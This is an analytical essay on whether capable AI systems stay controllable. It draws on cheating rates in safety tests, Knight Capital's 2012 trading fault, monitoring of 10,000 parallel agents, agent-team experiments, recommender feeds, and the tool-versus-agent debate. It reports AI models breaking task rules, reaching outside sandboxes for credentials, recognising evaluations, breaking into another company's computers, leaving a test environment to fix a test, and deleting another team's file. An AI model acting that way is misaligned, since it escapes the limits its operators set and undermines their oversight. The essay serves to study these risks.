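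Only two models in the table have both a learning score and a cheating rate, and their results do not give a clear answer. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 is the better learner and cheats more, as the controllability claim would suggest. But with the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheats least, scores 100% on the games, which would make it a nearly perfect learner. Both models cheat rarely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficient learning by itself makes a system break rules.

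Among the seven models with figures in both of the other two columns, the more consistent ones tended to cheat less, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The same careful training may produce both consistency and less cheating, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. The seven models also come from only three companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an earlier set of cheating rates, from cybersecurity tests, in July 2026. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. An automated monitor searched for cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

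AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and three of the five have ARC-AGI-3 scores. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores rise in the same order, from 0.18% to 0.43% to 7.8%. This is thin evidence that efficient learners are harder to control. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 18 times as high as GPT-5.5 but cheated in only six more runs, 60 against 54, which could easily be chance.

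The AISI and Gray Swan figures also aren't comparable enough to show that cheating fell sharply as models became better learners. The tasks and definitions of cheating differ, and the developers changed their training in the meantime. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how a company trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on what the model can do. The Gray Swan results fit this explanation, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

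A fairer comparison would test one model with its memory on and then off, as OpenAI did for the games, and count how often it cheated each time. This would change how well the system adapts without changing its training.

Anthropic's sandbox tests are slightly more relevant because they compare models from one company. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software, and Anthropic weakened this one to see whether models would reach outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

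Neither Mythos model has an ARC-AGI-3 score to compare, but the newer one is clearly capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, summarises early testimonials as describing a model that solves problems others do not. A developer can therefore make a very capable system break rules much less often. The weak version of the controllability claim is about ability, but the tests measured how often Mythos 5.2 tried to break rules, not what it could do if it tried. They therefore do not show that it is less able to get out of a sandbox.

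According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often, because they might find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

In any of these tests, a model that can work out the rules of a strange game from a few moves may also work out from a few clues that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate AISI test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

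## Speed and the number of copies

An operator can lose control of a program that learns nothing, if the program does enough damage before anyone stops it. Wiener gave speed as a reason for worry in 1960. A simple model adds the number of copies:

**harm before a stop = copies × actions per second × harm per action × total delay**

"Copies" is the number of instances of the program running at once, and "actions per second" is how fast each one works. "Harm per action" is an average over all the program's actions, including harmless ones. The total delay is the time, in seconds, that people take to detect the problem, decide to stop the program, and stop every copy.

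Say an online shop runs 20 copies of a program that answers complaints. Each copy sends a reply every ten seconds, or 0.1 per second, and a mistake in the price list makes the average reply give away £2 too much. The staff take 30 minutes to notice, 20 minutes to agree on a shutdown and 10 minutes to carry it out, or 3,600 seconds in all.

- 20 copies: 20 × 0.1 × £2 × 3,600 = £14,400
- 2,000 copies: 2,000 × 0.1 × £2 × 3,600 = £1,440,000

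If the staff could stop the program without asking anyone, they would save 20 minutes and a third of the money.

Learning efficiency is not in the formula. The shop loses the same amount whether the program learned its job from ten old complaints or ten million. Learning can change the formula's terms, as when a system learns to hide its mistakes and so delays detection, but so can a faster processor or a bigger budget for copies. The model is crude because it assumes that harm is steady and simply adds up. Real harm may level off, for instance once every customer has had a refund, or it may grow faster and faster.

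### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a fixed program. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

The program was a router. It took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test Power Peg again.

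In July 2012 a technician installed new software on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had previously switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, they started the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop.

From 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. They led to some 4 million trades in 397 million shares. In the terms of the model:

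- All copies together: 4,000,000 trades ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 trades per second
- Harm per action: $460 million ÷ 4,000,000 trades = $115 per trade
- Harm per second: 1,480 × $115 ≈ $170,000

Each minute of delay therefore cost about $10 million on average. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This estimate is rough because Knight did not lose the money steadily. The loss came from the billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares that the trades left it holding.

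From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading started at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

Knight therefore seems to have spent much of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and they had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well, which raised the number of faulty copies from one to as many as eight.

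The router had no aims of its own and could not have learned to resist anybody. The case is still hard to reconcile with the strong version of the controllability claim, because Knight did not direct the router's 4 million trades. The router was also skilled at sending orders, so this was not merely a failure of the tool. The case does less damage to the weak version, since nothing took control away from Knight and its staff eventually stopped the router. But control requires stopping a system in time, which they did not do.

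### Automatic cut-offs

Defenders of the claim can reply that markets regained control of programs like this with rate limits and automatic cut-offs, without changing how clever the programs were. Knight's case supports them on cut-offs. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, and the account ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. Those positions grew by an average of $2.5 million per second, so a cut-off at the limit would have stopped the router within about a second.

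A cut-off like this removes nearly all of the time spent detecting a fault and deciding what to do, and it doesn't require anyone to know what has gone wrong. Knight, for example, could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it and halted the router when they no longer matched. It already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when losses passed a limit.

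The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes or duplicates. Knight's compliance review had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule. Such a rule helps only if somebody checks that the cut-off is connected to the program.

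The defenders have a good reply, but they credit the limits with keeping people in control, and those limits would apply to a fast learner too. Their reply also depends on features of trading that many other jobs lack. A computer can add up dollars as fast as a program spends them, and the total is a decent measure of the danger. In Gray Swan's test, by contrast, an agent needed only one action to delete a file that another team was using, so a limit on actions per second would not have prevented the deletion.

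Limits on each copy may not limit the total. If a company lets each of 5,000 copies refund up to £100 a day without approval, a shared mistake can cost it £500,000 a day while every copy stays within its limit. Knight similarly had position limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

The threshold is hard to set where normal work comes in bursts. A limit on emergency calls low enough to catch a fault quickly might also shut the system down during a flood. Stopping the system must also be safe. If a program that adjusts ventilators stopped, staff or a simpler machine would have to take over at once.

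### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

A cut-off works even if no one understands what a program is doing, but checking the program's work gets harder as the number of copies grows. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations for the flow of fluids can break down, producing speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof in about 88 hours.

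If a person had watched each agent at running speed:

- 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours
- 880,000 ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 440 working years

This is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the work. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even longer, because they wrote at least seven times as fast as people read. They produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models work with. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute, one person would need about 3,250 working years to read them.

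The model behind these agents was probably an excellent learner, but the arithmetic would be the same for 10,000 copies of a poor one.

When there are too many messages to read, a random sample can show what agents usually do, but it is likely to miss a rare act that matters a great deal. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds each, a reviewer could read 3,000 of them in a little over eight hours. If one message in every thousand showed some bad habit, a random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If only one of the 2.7 million messages were dangerous, the chance of finding it would be about 0.1%.

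Summaries can cover all the agents' work, but they omit most of the detail. Even at 100 words per agent, summaries from 10,000 agents would total a million words, or about 67 hours of reading, so a supervisor would need summaries of the summaries. What a summary includes depends on its purpose. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them on to other groups. A summary written to help with a proof could easily omit that an agent had broken a rule.

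Machine-checked results save by far the most time. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People then have to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted, but they do not need to follow the agents' reasoning.

This lets people check the result, but not what the agents did to reach it. A proof is just as valid if the agents broke into someone's computers while working on it. That July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents working on Navier–Stokes throughout. Most jobs also have no equivalent of Lean. For example, a computer can't check whether 10,000 agents have given good advice about whom to hire.

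OpenAI did direct the work in a broader sense. Its researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem to prove or disprove. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. The researchers chose the problems and left the agents to decide how to solve them. This is a real form of control, and it is enough for mathematics if the agents can do no harm while they work.

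### Faults that copies share

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less able to catch one another's errors than people who do the same job, whose mistakes differ. If 1,000 copies each mishandled 1% of requests and their errors were independent, about ten copies would get any given request wrong, and a majority vote would practically always be right. If they all had exactly the same fault, they would all get the same 1% wrong, and voting would be useless. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

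Sharing also helps operators, because a developer who corrects one version can send the correction to every copy. This is one attraction of Drexler's fixed software. But the correction has to reach every copy, and at Knight it reached only seven of eight servers. The attempted repair then gave those seven the same fault as the eighth.

Copies can also behave differently in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent or to a team of nine agents, all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per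 patient.

No program could meet both goals. The test used the records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the cost comes to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models.

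The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles, with a safety goal of keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely to do these things. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for the three behaviours.

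In a way, each coder behaved like a good tool, doing its assigned part and not interfering with the rest. The researchers point out that an agent that takes initiative outside its assigned job can be dangerous too.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Teams whose agents reviewed each other's work did not consistently do better, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis job, a group chat helped some models but not others. Putting one coder in charge of safety and letting it change any part of the program worked better, though not equally well for every model.

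The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. The combination brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the news job, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The document on its own hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm. The researchers infer that the document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

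Because the two goals conflicted, a team that saved money at the patients' expense was not disobeying anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that operators may fail to predict what a team will do than that teams disobey operators. All five models were versions of Claude, and on the news job, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them. But the results expose a weakness in the delay model, in which harm per action does not depend on the number of copies, because adding copies can make each one's work more harmful.

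### Whose goal a feed serves

The harm from Knight's router was huge and obvious within an hour. A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, can do tiny amounts of harm to millions of people for years before anybody measures it, and no single recommendation would trigger a cut-off.

In his 2018 essay *What worries me about AI*, Chollet warned that mass manipulation does not require very advanced AI. He argued that companies that collect enough data could in theory build extremely accurate psychological profiles and predict, for example, that someone will start a new relationship in a few days. In a Twitter thread quoted in Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), he wrote that Facebook was "in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview".

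This warning is compatible with the controllability claim, because an algorithm that Facebook uses to control its users may itself be fully under Facebook's control. The evidence since 2018 supports a weaker version of Chollet's concern.

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, putting first what a user is most likely to click on, reply to or watch. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

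The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts typically differ), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political posts it served the company's goal better than its users' stated wishes.

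Following those wishes has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest how an algorithm can learn to work against what people value. They compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in the posts they could have seen. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the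 weight of a predicted like. An angry reply may therefore bring the user more posts like the one that provoked it. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally.

Experiments on real feeds confirm that ranking changes what people see, but its effects on their attitudes are smaller and less consistent. In a study led by William Brady, 2,000 Bluesky users each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The engagement feed did not significantly change what users posted, liked or shared. A third feed, which limited the influence of extreme users, reduced outrage, and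 after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to have Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed significantly.

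Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. Switching off an algorithm does not undo its earlier effects. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

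A platform could probably change its goal without ruining its business. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They tried five alternative rankings, such as one that promoted posts that appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and on Reddit by 0.2. However, users reported slightly fewer positive experiences. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes another experiment on X, in which re-ranking hostile political posts with a language model changed people's feelings towards the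 other party.

The company mostly controls such a feed by the test of the four abilities, because it can specify engagement as the goal, measure the results, change the ranking and switch it off. Users have much less control. They can choose whom to follow, and X let them choose a chronological feed in 2023, but 76% of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

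Even the company's control is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign to benefit its users. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and the platform unintentionally became more engaging, even after the campaign had ended.

The system in that experiment learned, but not necessarily efficiently. A large number of users can make up for inefficient learning, because each one supplies more examples. A recommender that needs a million examples to learn a new behavior will learn it in 100 seconds if its users provide 10,000 examples a second, while a system that needs only ten examples but gets one a day will take ten days.

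## Delegating open-ended tasks

Twitter's engineers gave their recommender a score to raise, which it could do only by changing the order of posts. Operators now often give AI systems open-ended tasks, in which they specify a result, let the system choose the steps, and leave many of the limits unstated.

A firm that sells garden furniture might ask an AI system to translate a catalogue page into German or to raise sales this quarter. Neither instruction lists the firm's limits on what the system may do, but far more of those limits matter for the second task.

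| | "Translate this page" | "Raise sales this quarter" |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Write one text | Anything its accounts and tools allow |
| Unstated limits | Keep the meaning and the prices. Leave nothing out. Use product names that German shoppers know. Keep unreleased prices secret. | Tell customers the truth. Don't sell below cost or promise stock that doesn't exist. Don't e-mail people who have opted out. Don't offer discounts that only bring forward next quarter's orders. Don't give credit to people who can't pay. Leave alone the big customer who is threatening to sue. |
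| Who can check | Anyone who reads both languages, before the page appears | Several departments, and partly only next quarter |

An instruction to take one step confines the system to that step. A firm that asks for a translation doesn't have to forbid discounts, because translating a page involves none. If the firm asks for higher sales, the system can use any method the firm hasn't ruled out, including discounts.

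Open-ended delegation weakens all four abilities that make up control. The firm can specify the sales figure, but not every acceptable way of reaching it. It can't predict whether the system will rewrite the advertisements or cut the prices. It has no natural moment to stop a bad idea, because nobody sees the idea before the system acts on it. It can forbid a method only after discovering it, and the system may then switch to another.

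In exchange, the firm can pursue higher sales without knowing how to achieve them, which may be why it uses the system. It would need that knowledge to order each step.

### Contracts with gaps

Employers have the same problem with people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that developers give an AI system to an employer's contract with a worker. Ideally, the contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists call this a complete contingent contract.

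Hardly anyone can write a contract that covers every contingency. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps, since it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People can't foresee everything, and writing terms for unlikely events may cost more than it is worth. Some events are hard to describe precisely or to prove in court. People also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then.

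Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels for most of these reasons in the design of AI rewards, and conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They were writing mainly about the rewards developers use in training, but their argument applies at least as well to a plain-English instruction that an operator types in ten seconds.

In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot earns a reward for each box and loses nothing for breaking the vase, so it ignores the vase. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because people read implied terms into contracts. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

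A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. But the patients might care very much if the vase were sacred and they believed that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think nobody could write all such norms into a machine. They conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult the norms of the people around them, as workers do.

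Language models have become much better at identifying the implied terms of a task since 2018. Their training text contains so much about offices and breakages that a good model could list most of these terms for a box-carrying job, such as not knocking over a vase on the way. But a model can know a limit and still break it. The agent in Gray Swan's test freed up storage by deleting another team's file, which is the same kind of side effect as knocking over the vase.

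Rewarding one result can also make people neglect others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who argued for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs may talk customers into repairs they don't need. Weakening the incentive for whatever is easy to measure can therefore work better. The furniture firm might do better to ask for a modest rise in sales instead of the largest possible one, or to count returns and complaints as well.

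Keeping a veto may not help much either. Another economic model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to carry the decision out. A manager who is allowed to cancel any discount but learns about the discounts a month later has only formal authority.

### The arithmetic of unstated limits

Even a system that nearly always respects each limit will often break at least one. If a task touches 100 unstated limits, and the system respects each with an independent probability of 0.99:

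**chance of respecting all of them = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37**

If only five limits apply to a translation, the system would respect all of them about 95% of the time. To match that rate on the larger task, it would have to respect each limit about 99.95% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The same 99% is compatible with very different patterns:

- If the failures are independent, 37% of tasks are clean.
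- If all the failures happen together, 99% of tasks are clean, and the other 1% break all 100 limits.
- If no two failures ever happen together, no task is clean, because every task breaks exactly one limit.

In all three patterns, the system breaks an average of one limit per task. An operator might well prefer the third pattern, in which every task has one small fault, to the second, in which everything occasionally goes wrong at once. Real failures probably fall between these two. A system that misunderstands the whole task will break many limits together, but Kelly and colleagues found that strong models often get just one of four similar questions wrong.

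A bigger problem is that the formula uses one probability for every limit, although a system is most likely to break the limits that most obstruct its goal. "Don't exaggerate how long the wood lasts" is harder to respect than "don't insult customers", because exaggeration increases sales and insults don't. The formula also counts a rude e-mail and a fraud as one breach each.

If the system stopped to ask for help in half of the cases in which it would otherwise have broken a limit, the probability of staying within each limit would rise to 0.995, and the chance of finishing the task without breaking any would rise to about 61%. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask might also be a sign that its goals match its operator's. They warn that a strategic machine could fake this sign by asking only where it already agrees with people or has little to lose.

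Human employees also break unstated limits, and if they did so 1% of the time, they would do no better in this calculation. Firms can still delegate to them because most breaches are small and someone usually notices them. The comparison supports delegating to AI systems only where most of their mistakes are also small and usually noticed.

### The dispute over tools and agents

Operators could avoid most of this by never letting a machine act on its own plans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, for neglecting this option. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

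Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person who reads both can reject the first.

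Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that people should by default picture very capable AI working as a tool. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe agents, so the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

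Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied the same year that a safe tool was much harder to build than to describe. A planner can't examine every possible plan, so what it recommends depends on how it searches. It may also be unable to give a useful explanation of its recommendation. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted.

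Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans people can understand creates its own problem, because the machine then selects its words for their effect on the listener. He relayed a reader's example in which someone asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient's despair makes the prediction come true.

He also disputed that software usually works by giving advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People forget about such programs because they notice only the ones that prompt them for a decision.

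Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each partly right. For their first few years, chatbots mostly fitted Karnofsky's picture, becoming remarkably general without acting on their own. His two steps can still be separated in many agents, because a language model proposes a command and the harness runs it, so an operator can require approval in between. But he was wrong to expect developers to stop at systems that don't act on their own. Yudkowsky was right that much useful software acts without asking and that people would struggle to check a machine's reasons. He also expected that even a planning tool would need specialists to work out the mathematics of what its user wants. That view looks weaker now, because language models interpret ordinary requests fairly well even though nobody has written down that mathematics.

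### Why developers built agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this outcome in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first argument is economic. People don't want good directions, Branwen writes, they want to be at their destination. A person who approves each step also slows the work down:

**greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the total time**

As machines get faster, the pressure to remove people from decisions grows. If a decision takes a machine five minutes and a person another five to approve, speeding up the machine can at most double the pace. Once the machine needs only one second, approval takes up 300 of the 301 seconds, and removing it would make the process about 300 times as fast.

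People may also stop being useful for checking an AI system's work. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. At first they chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including mouse slips.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. It can also limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen admits that this argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An operator concerned about control might not want to rely on that assumption.

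*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend that its user make it an agent. If someone asks for the best plan that uses their resources, the AI system is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it act.

The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, whether or not anyone wants this. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

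The evidence for the prediction about intelligence is less clear. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but developers usually apply it to models that first acquired broad abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text that they did not choose. Branwen's argument is also compatible with using tools wherever mistakes do more harm than delay. The essay lists regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the factors that might slow the adoption of agents.

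### Drexler's services

Drexler agrees that people want results, but denies that they need a general agent to get them. In his view, AI systems deliver value by providing services, and agents are one kind of product among many. His example of a safe service is translation: a system could translate better than any human and still do nothing but translate. Translation benefits from wide knowledge of the world, so wide knowledge does not by itself make a task open-ended.

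By this method, the furniture firm would divide the job of raising sales among several services. One could forecast demand, another suggest prices and a third draft advertisements, and a manager would choose among the results. Drexler expects competition to give firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, because human guidance adds value to these decisions.

Drexler also answers Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. A system can rank each option by what would happen if the client chose it, ignoring how likely the advice is to make the client choose it. The system then gains nothing by being persuasive. He concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages.

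Products built since 2019 partly support Drexler's view. Translation, transcription and image recognition are widely used as limited services. People also still make many strategic decisions. OpenAI's researchers, for example, chose which mathematical problems their 10,000 agents should work on. But a firm in 2026 can get all its services from one general model and give that model the firm's passwords too. Dividing the work also takes effort from somebody who understands it, while an open-ended instruction such as "raise sales this quarter" is quick to write. Drexler showed that there is a safer way to get much of the same value, but not that operators will choose it.

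### How long a task an agent can finish

The most widely used measure of delegation comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks that people have also done, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

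Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks that long.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures are consistent, since 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September at that rate.

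The doubling time seems more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also don't all represent the same advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

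Operators usually want a better than 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in METR's risk report of May 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of only about an hour and a half. The same report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because the agent had used means that the testers did not accept.

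METR's standard tasks also differ from open-ended ones in that they come with clear instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. A 12-hour horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out many steps without help, but weak evidence that it can work out what its operator left unsaid.

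The more open-ended tasks in the November update support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

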